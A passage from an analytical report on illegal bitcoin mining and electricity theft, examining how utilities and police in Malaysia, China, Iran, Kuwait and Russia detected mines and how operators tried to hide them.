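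The margin has shrunk since April 2024, when bitcoin's rules halved the number of new coins miners receive. Azzuhri told DW that after such a cut, "mining only makes sense if your power is extremely cheap or stolen".

### About 25 machines a raid

Malaysia's home ministry, which oversees the police, has published separate figures. From 2022 to May 2026, the authorities carried out 3,049 raids, seized 75,578 mining machines and arrested 629 people, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews. The numbers come from a statement to parliament by the deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar Nasarah. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) confirms the number of arrests and the approximate number of machines. If each machine draws 3.3 kW, the average raid found:

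75,578 machines ÷ 3,049 raids = 24.8 machines

24.8 × 3.3 kW = 82 kW

The 3.3 kW figure is an assumption, but it fits the Klang case. Officials there also raided a house that drew more than 120 amps and used nearly RM9,000 of electricity a month. On a 240-volt supply, that implies a price of about RM0.43 per kWh. Each machine above the shops used RM1,000 of electricity a month, which at this price would be about 2,300 kWh, or a constant load of 3.2 kW.

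A load of about 80 kW equals the average draw of nearly 70 American homes. It is negligible on a national grid, but on a street of 50 such homes, a single mine would more than double the load on the transformer. Running all at once, the seized machines would have drawn about 250 MW (250,000 kW), but they were spread over thousands of shops and houses.

Many sites have fewer machines than the average per raid, because one raid can cover several premises. The Johor machines were in four rented premises, about 18 in each. Two houses that officials inspected in the eastern city of Kuantan in May 2026 were together costing TNB about RM34,000 a month, which would correspond to about 17 machines in each house.

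Police made only about one arrest for every five raids. Mining machines need little attention, so there is often nobody on site to arrest. In February 2026, officials cut off power to an unoccupied house in Melaka that was taking about RM8,000 of electricity a month and disrupting the supply to three neighboring homes. They arrested nobody, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

### Smart meters, transformer meters and a list of tenants

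TNB looks for unusual patterns in customers' consumption and has been installing smart meters, which can alert it to tampering. Peninsular Malaysia had 5.56 million smart meters by 2025, according to Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026). Fadillah told parliament in February 2026 that smart meters and distribution transformer meters (DTMs) had improved the detection of theft. Between 2021 and 2025, TNB detected 5,133 cases of theft, which cost it RM41 million, among customers with smart meters.

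That is about RM8,000 per case, compared with RM330,000 for the average mining premises. A mine with 25 machines would steal RM8,000 of power in about ten days. TNB may have caught some miners that quickly, but most of the cases were probably ordinary customers who tampered with their meters to lower a household or business bill. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well smart meters find mines.

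A mine in Kuantan shows why customers' meter readings alone may not be enough to detect theft. TNB raided 33 premises there in 2019. At one, the meter showed 3 amps while another 1,500 amps went unmetered, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB loses RM3.2 million to Bitcoin miners in Kuantan* (2019). The customer's monthly bill was RM219 instead of RM108,000. A smart meter in the same position would also have recorded 3 amps.

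An energy balance with transformer meters can detect this kind of theft. According to The Vibes, TNB is piloting these meters at substations to look for abnormal consumption and "energy gaps". Fadillah's figures for 2021 to 2025 cover only smart meters. It is unclear how many transformers have a meter or how many mines they have helped find.

TNB also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of premises it suspects. *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (Yunus and Yusof, 2025) quotes Fadillah as saying that the database "forms the basis for enforcement inspections". It could help TNB recognize a tenant who moves from one shop to another, but only if TNB knows who the tenant is. In January 2025, 45 owners of homes and businesses said that tenants had stolen their identities to mine bitcoin, leaving them with RM8.5 million in electricity charges. Some landlords leave the electricity account in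 their own name, so the database may list an owner who has never seen the machines.

Officials also use drones and handheld thermal devices to look for heat. Weeks and colleagues describe drones flying over rows of shops and abandoned houses, and police on the ground with sensors that detect irregular power use. An empty shop that gives off as much heat as 25 mining machines is suspicious because it has no ordinary business to explain the heat, as a busy bakery would. But the ministry has not said how many mines the drones have found, and some miners install shields to hide the heat.

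TNB said in May 2025 that it was using artificial intelligence to flag suspicious consumption and had proposed stricter laws. In November, the government set up a committee that includes the finance ministry, the central bank and TNB. At its first meeting, members debated whether to recommend a ban on bitcoin mining. A ban would let officials act against miners who pay for their power, but it might also drive some of them to steal it.

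### Noise, fires and power cuts

Reports of individual raids give a better idea of which methods have worked. In several, the first sign was something neighbors saw or heard. In June 2022, noise complaints led police to 36 machines in a house in Sepang, south of Kuala Lumpur, according to The Vibes' *Loud noises expose bitcoin mining activity* (2022). In February 2025, a woman reported an explosion and smoke at a house in Bandar Puncak Alam, northwest of the capital. Firefighters and police broke in and found that modified wiring had shorted, and TNB staff found an illegal connection that afternoon, according to The Sun's *Explosion smoke lead to discovery of illegal bitcoin mining activity*. Sinar Daily's *Blast in Bandar Puncak Alam leads to Bitcoin mining crackdown* (2025) reported that police seized nine machines.

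An overloaded cable can also expose a mine. In Miri, a city in the Bornean state of Sarawak, the local utility, Sarawak Energy, investigated a power cut and found a burnt cable. It then noticed that one house in the area was using an unusual amount of electricity, and when it inspected the house with the police, they found 30 machines, according to Lihan, a reporter for the New Sarawak Tribune.

Elsewhere in Sarawak, utility staff found a mine during a routine inspection. Sarawak Energy's *Illegal Crypto Mining Operation Busted in Abandoned Marudi House* (2025) describes three machines in a remote wooden house, with cables running directly from a power pole. The mine's load of about 10 kW might not have been noticeable on a long rural line, but a technician could see the cables. TNB does not supply Sarawak, so neither case is likely to be among its 13,827 premises.

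If TNB's figures are right, tips from the public cannot explain most of the mines it found. *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms* (The Star, 2025) presents those figures in a confusing way. It gives the average number of complaints about cryptocurrency from 2020 to 2024 as 1,699, and also as 340 a month, which would be over 4,000 a year. The first number is probably the five-year total and the second the yearly average, since 1,699 divided by five is about 340. TNB recorded about 11,500 mining cases in that time, so even if every complaint had exposed a different mine, complaints would account for only about 15 percent of the cases.

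One complaint can lead to several mines, however, and people who report a power cut may not know that a mine caused it. After complaints in one district, police inspected 75 premises and found mining with stolen electricity at 30 of them, according to *Malaysia Seizes 1,720 Bitcoin Mining Machines in Electricity Theft Crackdown*, a report published on a cryptocurrency site. In the 2019 Kuantan operation, TNB found evidence of mining at 23 of 33 premises and said people at the other ten had learned of the raid and destroyed the evidence. These hit rates, 40 and 70 percent, are higher than Endesa's in Spain, but they come from two operations that officials chose to publicize.

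No published account of a raid says that a transformer meter gave the first sign of theft. Many accounts leave out how the search began, so this doesn't show that the meters have failed. Astro Awani's *Polis rampas 75 mesin lombong bitcoin haram di Teluk Intan* (2026) and its *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*, about a raid in November 2026, say only that police worked with TNB. In the Johor case, the state's police chief credited intelligence and information shared with TNB, according to Londing's *Sindiket lombong bitcoin tumpas, kaut untung RM100,000 sebulan* (2026). That information could have come from a transformer, a customer's meter, the tenant database or a technician.

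### Two raids from first sign to seizure

The best-documented search that began with power cuts was in Kajang, southeast of Kuala Lumpur, where customers complained that their supply kept failing. The Energy Commission (Suruhanjaya Tenaga), which regulates electricity in Peninsular Malaysia, and TNB then watched the area. On October 4, 2022, officials and police entered five unoccupied premises and seized 349 machines, along with fans and wiring. The miners had connected the machines directly to the supply, bypassing the meters. In *ST Rampas Mesin Bitcoin Bernilai Lebih RM 2 Juta Dalam Operasi Bersepadu* (2022), the Commission estimated TNB's loss at more than RM1.3 million.

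At RM1,000 per machine each month, that would be just under four months of stolen power. The five premises would have drawn about 230 kW each, enough to explain the failures next door. In July 2024, the government disposed of 2,022 seized items, including mining machines from October 2022, according to The Block's *Malaysian crypto miners stole $722 million worth of power*.

Intelligence from the Energy Commission and TNB led to the search of the Klang shop building. Azis accompanied the 20 officers and described the search in *Sindiket bitcoin berlindung di kawasan tumpuan untuk elak dikesan* (2025). Grocery shops occupied the ground floor, and the floor above looked vacant. Officers opened the meter box on the stairs and found extra wires that carried current around the meter. The miners had also tapped the meter box of neighboring premises. Unusually hot spots on the wiring showed that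 a large current was flowing that the meter did not record.

Nobody answered the door, so TNB's anti-theft team cut through three layers of metal. They found the 50 machines inside, which had apparently been running day and night. The team switched off the supply and the Commission seized the equipment. A man who said he owned the premises told officers he did not know about the mining. The tenant had paid the rent through a cash deposit machine, which made the tenant hard to trace.

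TNB already knew about the address. It had raided the premises five times and used its authority to cut off the supply, but the miners came back. Seizing 50 machines costs them more than a disconnection, although they can replace the machines and start again elsewhere.

### More theft or better detection?

In Melaka, TNB detected 30 mining cases in 2024 and 85 in 2025. A state official, Mohd Noor Helmy Abdul Halem, concluded that mining was becoming more active there. Theft cases among smart-meter customers nationwide also rose, from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, but Fadillah attributed that rise to better technology, which he said had found cases that would previously have gone unnoticed.

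Losses in Melaka rose from RM10.46 million to RM29.63 million, but the average loss per case was almost exactly the same in both years, about RM348,600. Losses at real mines vary widely, so TNB may have multiplied the number of cases by a standard amount. If so, the rise in losses adds no evidence for the state official's claim beyond the number of cases. If TNB calculated its national losses in a similar way, we can also learn little from the average of RM330,000 about how long mines typically ran before TNB found them.

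The national counts of mining cases are more informative:

| Period | Mining-related theft cases | Average per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 610 | 51 | The Star |
| 2020–2024 | 2,303 a year | 192 | The Star |
| 2024 | 2,397 | 200 | The Star |
| January to June 2025 | 1,800 | 300 | The Vibes |
| January to early October 2025 | About 3,000 | About 330 | Weeks and colleagues |

The Star's headline compares 2024 with 2018, but most of the increase happened years before 2024. The 2024 count was only slightly above the yearly average for 2020 to 2024, even though theft cases among smart-meter customers had more than tripled since 2021. If better meters were the main reason TNB found mines, the number of mining cases should probably have risen with the theft cases.

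The number then jumped in 2025, when bitcoin reached record prices. In The Vibes' *Bitcoin power theft costs Malaysia RM4.8 billion says deputy minister* (2025), the deputy energy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, said the high price had made more people willing to risk stealing power. The timing supports this. The new committee cannot have caused the jump, because the government set it up only in November, but TNB and the police may also have carried out more inspections that year.

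Melaka's count rose much faster than the national one, so something local probably contributed. A group of miners may have moved into the state, or officials there may have searched harder. The number of premises they inspected would help distinguish these explanations. For example, if they inspected 100 in 2024 and 283 in 2025, the share with mines would have been 30 percent in both years, and the extra cases could have come entirely from extra inspections.

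The total of 13,827 premises probably also counts some addresses more than once. TNB's average for 2020 to 2024 implies about 11,515 cases over those years, which leaves about 2,312 of the total for the first eight months of 2025. That is between the 1,800 cases recorded by June and the 3,000 by early October, which suggests that the ministry added up cases rather than distinct addresses. If so, the Klang shop building could account for several of them.

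### Thailand and Laos

Thai police found similar sites in March 2025, when they seized dozens of machines from abandoned houses near Bangkok. They estimated that the miners had stolen about $327,000 of electricity, according to DW. Thailand's Department of Special Investigation has since said that it expanded its inquiry from electricity theft at mines to suspected money laundering of more than 10 billion baht a year (DSI, 2026). Financial records could identify the people behind a mine even when officers find an empty house, as in Melaka.

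After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, Laos let a handful of companies mine with surplus hydropower. DW reports that the Lao government decided in October 2025 to end the program because mining had brought few jobs and used too much power in the dry season, when the dams produce less. The government expected to stop supplying the miners with power by early 2026. It had approved the companies itself, so it could cut off their electricity without searching for them.

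## How much mining survived where governments banned it?

Unlike Laos, most governments that ban mining have to find the mines first. China, Iran, Kuwait and Russia have all tried with state-controlled grids, and a large amount of mining survived in China and Iran. It is hard to know exactly how much because most published figures are estimates.

### China's missing and returning miners

In early 2020, China had about 69 percent of the world's bitcoin mining, according to a University of Cambridge estimate reported by Fortune (2021). The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) shows that this share was already falling before the government acted.

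Chinese provinces began closing mines in the spring of 2021. In June, Sichuan ordered 26 suspected mines to close and told power companies to look for others and cut them off. A nationwide ban followed in September. Many of the first mines to close had operated openly, so the power companies already knew where they were. To find hidden ones, Jiangsu province's communications regulator searched internet traffic. That autumn it reported 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, some of them at government bodies and universities, and estimated that they used 260,000 kWh a day, an average of about 11 MW.

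Many machines did stop. The network's total hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27, 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining – an (un)surprising resurgence?* (2022). One EH/s is a million trillion calculations per second, the output of 5,000 Antminer S21s. By December 21, the hashrate had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban. Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how often miners win rewards, without knowing where the machines are.

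Cambridge also estimated where the machines were. It put China's share at practically zero in July and August 2021, 22.3 percent in September, and 21.1 percent in January 2022, when only the United States had a larger share.

### How researchers locate the machines

Most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and divides the rewards among them. The machines connect to the pool's servers, so the pool can see their internet addresses. Everyone else can see only where the pool's servers are, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025).

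Cambridge therefore asked pools for data. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four pools used their miners' addresses to calculate totals for each country, which they sent to Cambridge. These pools had between 32 and 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and Cambridge assumed that the rest of the hashrate had the same geographical distribution. Most of the sampled pools were once based in China, so they may have had more Chinese customers than other pools. If the pools outside the sample had had no Chinese miners in January 2022, China's true share would have been about 7 percent.

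Miners can also hide their location by using a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay, which passes their traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the pool records that computer's address. Cambridge's figures put 3.1 percent of mining in Germany and 2.0 percent in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Miners normally prefer a nearby relay because a distant one delays messages, which can reduce their rewards, but they may accept that loss to stay hidden after a sudden ban.

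Relays probably explain much of China's apparent return. Cambridge's shares imply that the whole network grew by 16 EH/s, from about 121 EH/s in August 2021 to 137 EH/s in September. Reported mining in China rose by 30 EH/s in the same month, so at least 14 EH/s must have disappeared from other countries' figures. Miners could hardly have moved that many machines back to China, and found hidden buildings and power for them, within a month. More likely, many of the machines had never left, and their owners had stopped using foreign relays.

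The estimate of zero was therefore almost certainly wrong, but nobody knows the right number. Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, told The Block that it was unclear how many miners in China had switched off that summer (*New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*).

### From a share to megawatts

To convert hashrate into electrical load, we multiply it by the energy a typical machine uses per calculation. Cambridge's figures for January 2022 imply about 39.6 EH/s in China. In *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, Neumueller (2023) estimates that machines worldwide used an average of 63.6 joules per trillion calculations in 2021. If Chinese machines were typical, their load was:

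39.6 million trillion calculations per second × 63.6 joules per trillion = 2,520 MW

Mining machines have since become much more efficient. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* describes preliminary Cambridge research that put the network's electricity use at about 190 billion kWh a year in December 2025, an average load of 21,700 MW. Dividing that load by a total hashrate of about 1,066 EH/s gives 20.4 joules per trillion calculations.

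More recent estimates of China's hashrate come from Hashrate Index, the trade publication that tested the S21. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), the estimates combine pool data with information on machine sales and the software that miners install, so they depend less on internet addresses.

| Period | China's share | Hashrate (EH/s) | Estimated load (MW) | Source for share |
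|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | About 0% | About 0 | Unknown | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | 1,900 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | 2,500 | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | 3,000 | Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 2,300 | Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* |

China's share of global hashrate has fallen by more than 40 percent since January 2022, but its hashrate has nearly tripled and its mining load has hardly changed. These load estimates are rough because hidden miners may use older machines than the world average. China's mid-2026 load would be about 3,450 MW if its machines used 30 joules per trillion calculations, and about 2,000 MW if they were all S21s.

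Even the lower figure is nearly 200 times the load that Jiangsu found in 2021. But China uses roughly 10 trillion kWh of electricity a year, and a 2,300 MW load running continuously would account for only about 0.2 percent of that. Spread over many sites, it would not stand out in national statistics.

Other evidence supports the conclusion that mining continues. A November 2025 Reuters report (via LexisNexis) says that the mining-machine maker Canaan's sales in China were recovering quickly. It quotes a miner in Xinjiang, in the far west, who started the previous year and said the region produces a lot of power it cannot send elsewhere. According to Blockhead's summary, *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), the report also mentions surplus space in data centers.

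Cambridge's 2025 industry report lists no mining in China, but its data come from 49 companies that volunteered to answer a survey, and companies that are breaking the law have good reason not to take part.

### How a drop in hashrate can mislead

In December 2025, Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, said the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day, roughly 8 percent of the total, and that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cites similar accounts from people in the industry. If these accounts were right, the authorities had closed about two-thirds of China's remaining mining within days.

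However, a one-day change is weak evidence. The network issues about 144 rewards a day, and chance alone typically changes that number by about 12, or 8 percent. The seven-day average, which chance affects less, fell by 5.6 percent, so the dip was probably real. But TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the hashrate that individual pools reported and estimated the crackdown's impact at only about 20 EH/s, or roughly 400 MW.

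Later estimates fit the smaller number better. Philpot puts China at about 120 EH/s in March 2026, down 25 EH/s from late 2025. The inspections in Xinjiang may have caused part of that decline. Bitcoin's price had also fallen by about half since October, which made older machines unprofitable everywhere, and US hashrate fell too.

### Iran: an estimate that barely changes

Iran licenses some miners but has repeatedly tried to shut down the rest. In May 2021, during a wave of blackouts, it banned all mining until late September. Fortune reported that 85 percent of mining was unlicensed, and that the government was using spies to find machines hidden in places from homes to mosques. The grid operator, Tavanir, said the 50 licensed centers used 209 MW. If the 85 percent refers to electricity, the whole industry used about 1,390 MW, including about 1,180 MW used by unlicensed miners.

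Iran's ban did not stop mining. Cambridge's pool data still showed 3.75 EH/s there in August 2021, which would have needed about 240 MW. By January 2022 the figure had dropped to 0.23 EH/s, but miners may have started using relays to hide their location.

Officials now give almost the same total as in 2021. Akbar Hasan Beklou, who runs Tehran Province's electricity distribution company, said Iran had about 427,000 active machines using more than 1,400 MW, according to WANA, an Iranian news agency. CoinGeek reports that Beklou considered 95 percent of them illegal. That is about 3.3 kW per machine, close to the rating of a modern model, so the power figure may be an estimated number of machines multiplied by a standard rating. Neither report gives a method for counting machines that the authorities had not found.

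The machines that inspectors seized in Tehran Province drew less power, an average of 2.3 kW each. Inspectors found 1,465 of them at 104 farms, with a total load of 3,359 kW. If all 427,000 machines drew the same amount, they would use about 980 MW.

The hashrate estimates suggest a still lower load. Philpot estimates Iran's hashrate at 7 EH/s in mid-2025. To draw 1,400 MW at that rate, Iranian machines would have needed to use 200 joules per trillion calculations, about ten times the world average and twice as much as an Antminer S9, a 2016 model. Old machines could explain part of the gap, and Hashrate Index may be missing miners who use relays, but the official total is probably too high.

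Seizures account for only a small fraction of Iran's illegal mining. Over 18 months, Iran closed 1,620 illegal farms with a combined load of 250 MW (CoinDesk, 2021). In July 2025, officials announced that they had seized 9,404 machines in Tehran (Pande, 2025, *Iran Confiscates Over 9,400 Illegal Mining Rigs Operating In Tehran*), about 2 percent of Beklou's national total. The government also offers cash rewards for reporting illegal mines, according to Traders Union's *Iran launches nationwide raids to protect power grid from miners*, but the results of those tips are unclear.

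Subsidized electricity keeps attracting miners. CoinGeek cites an estimate that the power needed to mine one bitcoin in Iran costs $1,324. At the network's average consumption in December 2025, mining a bitcoin took about 1.2 million kWh, so the estimate implies a price of about a tenth of a US cent per kWh. At that price, an S21 mining machine costs about $3 a month to run, compared with $416 at the average US residential price.

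Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s in 2026, but Philpot attributes this to US and Israeli strikes in late February that damaged the country's energy infrastructure. The National (2026) reported that in June a deputy energy minister was still complaining about illegal miners.

### Kuwait: a district before and after

Kuwait provides better evidence of what a crackdown achieved. *Kuwait cuts off crypto mining to save power* (Singh and Hamill-Stewart, 2025) reports that the country was short of electricity before the summer of 2025, so the government told factories to stop work for six hours a day and began a campaign against mining, which is illegal there.

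The campaign concentrated on Al-Wafrah, in the far south of Kuwait. The electricity ministry had said that people were mining in about 100 homes there and that some of these used up to 20 times the normal amount of power. In the week after the operation, the district's consumption fell by 55 percent, according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reports a 60 percent drop in load. The two figures may cover different days, or one may measure energy and the other peak load.

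A drop like this is good evidence of the total mining load because nobody has to guess the number of machines, their efficiency or whether they bypassed the meter. All of the machines' power came through the district's supply, and most other uses should have stayed about the same. The drop also includes mines that inspectors never found, if their owners switched off in fear of a raid. If mining caused the whole 55 percent drop, the mines had been using about 1.2 times as much electricity as everything else in the district.

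Other changes in the same week could distort the result, but the weather probably didn't exaggerate it, because Kuwait gets hotter in late April and people use more air conditioning. The ministry's percentages would be more useful with the readings behind them and a comparison with a similar district. A later measurement would show whether the miners came back or moved elsewhere.

The district's large drop came from a tiny part of the world's mining. Cambridge estimated Kuwait's share at 0.05 percent in 2022, which would have been about 5 MW.

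### Russia: bans in some regions, theft in others

Russia allows mining in most of the country, but in 2025 it banned mining in several regions short of power, including the republics of the North Caucasus and the southern part of Irkutsk region in Siberia. Elsewhere, a government decree limits unregistered individuals to 6,000 kWh a month for mining, enough to run two Antminer S21 mining machines. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation (2025) heard a challenge to part of the decree.

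We can't tell from the national hashrate whether the regional bans work, because most Russian mining is legal. In Irkutsk, the electricity supplier has identified about 8,000 illegal farms, according to *Illegal crypto mining disguised as farm heating* (2026) from Ultramining, a site that covers the industry. Many of them use cheap household power. The number shows that illegal mining is common there, but to judge the ban's effect we would also need to know how many farms were running before it and how many the supplier has closed.

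The 3.2 MW drop in load during the internet shutdown in two Dagestan villages is a firmer figure because it was measured, although it may have included some equipment other than mining machines.

Recent cases of power theft are more useful for learning how mines are found. Several involve Rosseti, the state-controlled company that runs most of Russia's distribution grids.

| Place and date of report | What officials found | What first drew attention |
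|---|---|---|
| Dubrovka, Bryansk region, May 2026 | 42 machines in an abandoned building | An inspection of places with high energy losses |
| Perm, June 2026 | 22 machines in a garage | Suspected illegal connection, source not given |
| Near Anapa, August 2026 | About 300 machines | Not given; the utility and police raided together |
| Krasnoyarsk region, April 2026 | A mine at an agricultural site, with altered metering at a substation | The energy supplier reported suspected theft |
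| Voronezh, April 2026 | Mines in three rented flats and a warehouse | A landlord could not get into a flat |

The Dubrovka case, which Rosseti Centre (2026) reported, is a clear example of a mine found through missing power. The company put the theft at almost 226,000 kWh. If each machine drew 3.3 kW, the machines would have used that much in about 68 days, so the mine may have run for only about two months before the company found it.

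The Anapa figure looks more like an estimate than a measurement. EnergyLand's *В Анапе пресечено незаконное подключение к электросетям майнинговой фермы* (2026) reports more than 24 million kWh of unmetered use. Drawing 3.3 kW each, 300 machines would need nearly three years to use that much. They may have run that long, or there may once have been more of them. But a utility has to calculate unmetered use, and this one may have assumed that the miners used the full capacity of their cable.

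The Anapa mine's bill is also unusually large compared with ordinary theft. Two Rosseti companies in central Russia found 1,479 cases of unmetered or uncontracted use in the first half of 2026, totaling 34.2 million kWh (Rosseti Centre, 2026). The average case was about 23,000 kWh, a thousandth of the Anapa figure.

### Which loads did anyone measure?

The largest numbers in these cases have the weakest basis.

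| Load | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All mining in China, mid-2026 | About 2,300 MW | Calculated from hashrate and average efficiency |
| All mining in Iran | More than 1,400 MW | Officials' estimate, method not given |
| 1,620 illegal farms in Iran | 250 MW | Official total for farms found |
| Licensed centers in Iran, 2021 | 209 MW | Grid operator's figure, probably metered |
| 104 farms in Tehran Province | 3.4 MW | Official total for machines seized |
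| Two villages in Dagestan | 3.2 MW | Measured drop when the internet went off |
| Al-Wafrah, Kuwait | 55% of the district's consumption | Measured drop after the crackdown |

Officials may prefer a high estimate if they want money for the grid or someone to blame for blackouts, and a low one if they have promised to eliminate mining. A measured drop leaves them less room to choose, but it covers only the area measured.

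### Why bans worked better in some places

Cheap power alone did not protect miners. Kuwaiti households pay only about 0.7 US cents per kWh, yet the crackdown there apparently had a large effect. The mines were in a small area where the ministry could measure total consumption, and it already knew of about 100 of the homes involved. Iran also has very cheap power, but its miners are spread across a large country, and some mask their consumption with that of factories that normally use a lot of electricity. Iranian miners would save little money by bypassing the meter, so many should appear in the billing records.

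Metering matters more where miners steal power, as in Dubrovka, where power losses led inspectors to the building. In China, however, Cambridge found that underground miners often used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. Better customer meters cannot detect a mine that buys its power directly from a small hydroelectric plant.

Some officials also helped miners. In 2023, a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and for abusing power to support a mining company. Officials there had disguised the company's electricity use in the city's statistics. In the Voronezh case, where a landlord exposed the mine, the suspect worked for a regional power company, according to Ultramining's *Illegal Crypto Mining Farms Found in Voronezh* (2026).

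A state can also break its own ban or exempt itself from it. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but its hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Philpot explains that the state runs most of the country's mines and still closes private ones that use the residential grid. Iran's leaders have reportedly used mining to get around sanctions while Tavanir searches for unlicensed machines.

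Penalties vary, but there is little evidence that they determined how much mining survived. The owner of the Perm mine faces up to two years in prison, according to EnergyLand's *По инициативе «Россети Урал» в Пермском крае возбуждено уголовное дело* (2026). In Malaysia, thousands of miners have stolen power despite the threat of prison. In 2021, Tavanir said it would fine unlicensed miners who used subsidized power an amount equal to the loss they caused. If that were the only penalty, a miner who was certain to be caught would just break even on the subsidy, and one with a 10 percent chance of being caught would expect to keep most of it. Losing the machines costs a miner more than the fine, but inspectors have to find them first.

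## How did operators try to stay hidden, and what gave them away?

Growers and miners have mostly used six methods to hide from inspectors, often combining two or three. Each method weakened one clue to the site, but nearly all created another.

| Method | Example | What it hid | New clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing power | A mine in Kuantan, Malaysia, with 1,500 unmetered amps | The customer's consumption | A gap in the utility's accounts, overheated wiring |
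| Splitting up among rented premises | Mines in three flats and a warehouse in Voronezh, Russia | The size of the whole operation | More landlords and neighbors |
| More efficient equipment | Growers in Sacramento, according to the city | Some of the consumption and heat | Little, but the lamps still follow a timer |
| Hiding inside a business that uses a lot of power | A mine in a Lithuanian factory | The mine's share of the total | Machines that coworkers can come across |
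| Using a generator or a remote source | A mine near a dam in Puebla, Mexico | Noise and any customer record | A large power connection, heat in a forest |
| Recruiting insiders | Officials in Fuzhou, China, who disguised a mine's electricity use | The mine's place in official statistics | Accomplices and bribes |

### Does stealing power prevent detection?

A grower who bypasses the meter stays off a list of heavy users, but gives the utility much more reason to search than a paying grower does, because the utility is losing money. Diplock and Plecas estimated that the average power-stealing farm in British Columbia took 181,440 kWh a year, worth almost C$16,000 at BC Hydro's higher residential rate.

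Illegal wiring also causes fires. *The Criminal Justice Response to Marihuana Growing Operations in B.C* (Chin, Dandurand and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 1,123 police files on suspected farms in Surrey, Richmond and Mission from January 1997 to June 2000. About 24 percent of cases involved a bypass and 5 percent a fire, and nearly all the fires seemed to result from attempts to get around the meter. Taken at face value, about one in five of the known farms with a bypass caught fire. The true risk must be lower, because a fire exposes a farm that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and officers did not always check for a bypass.

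Heavy loads can also damage the grid. BC Hydro's *Marijuana grow-ops, safety and electrical theft* lists power cuts and the early failure of distribution transformers among the effects of cannabis farms. A utility can install a larger transformer for a load it knows about, but not for an unrecorded one. In Kajang and Miri, Malaysia, power cuts led officials to hidden cryptocurrency mines.

Rough figures give no sign that stealing power makes a farm much harder to find. About 52 percent of the farms in the police cases that Diplock and Plecas used were stealing power, and former illegal growers told them that about half of all growers did so. If both figures are right, police found the thieves at about the same rate as the growers who paid. However, the former growers were giving only an impression, and the farms that stole power were larger, which may have canceled out some of the protection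 that theft gave them.

### Does splitting up an operation prevent detection?

An operator who wants every site to look like an ordinary home needs many homes. In British Columbia, the threshold was 93 kWh a day, and an average home used about 31 kWh. A grow lamp averages about 14 kWh a day over a whole crop, so a grower who paid for the power could run only four lamps in an occupied house without crossing the threshold, even ignoring fans and cooling. The average farm that stole power had 36 lamps, which would have to be split among nine houses to stay under the threshold.

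Some growers who paid for their power may have stayed small for this reason. BC Hydro's investigators estimated that such farms had ten lamps on average, compared with about 22 in the police cases. Diplock and Plecas thought the lower figure might be accurate in towns with safety inspections, where inspectors would notice larger farms. They also warned that the inspections might be pushing growers into parts of the province without them.

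Miners have less scope to spread out because each machine earns so little. In the Johor case, each machine earned RM1,100 to RM1,400 a month, which would hardly pay for a house. Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the miners spread their machines over four rented premises and ran them around the clock. Splitting the operation made each site smaller, but none looked normal, because about 18 machines at 3.3 kW each would have drawn 59 kW, nearly 50 times as much as the average American home.

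Every additional site also brings another landlord, more neighbors, and more trips to deliver or repair equipment. Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance of discovery in a year, independent of the others. With nine sites, the chance that officials discover at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

If nothing connects the nine sites, the operator loses only a ninth of the business with each discovery, but still loses an average of 10 percent a year. If police can trace the other sites from one through a tenant's name or a shared worker, the operator has a 61 percent chance of losing everything in a year. To do no worse than with a single large site, the operator would then need to cut the annual risk of discovery at each small site to about 1.2 percent.

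The Voronezh mines were discovered through a single landlord. Landlords also provided the first lead in 19 percent of the British Columbia files.

### More efficient equipment

Efficient lamps reduce electricity use and heat, which makes them the only method in the table that creates no obvious new clue. Sacramento's police responded by lowering their threshold. But the savings can disappear if the grower wants the same harvest. At the low yields that SevenLeaves first got from LEDs, each pound of cannabis would take 8 to 17 percent more electricity than with sodium lamps. The disadvantage may have been temporary, since a later crop did much better.

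Competition has forced miners to add machines, so better efficiency hasn't let them stay small. By December 2025, a miner could have maintained its December 2021 hashrate on about a third of the power. But the network's hashrate had grown more than fivefold and the reward had halved, so the miner would have won only about 9 percent as many new coins.

### A mine inside a factory

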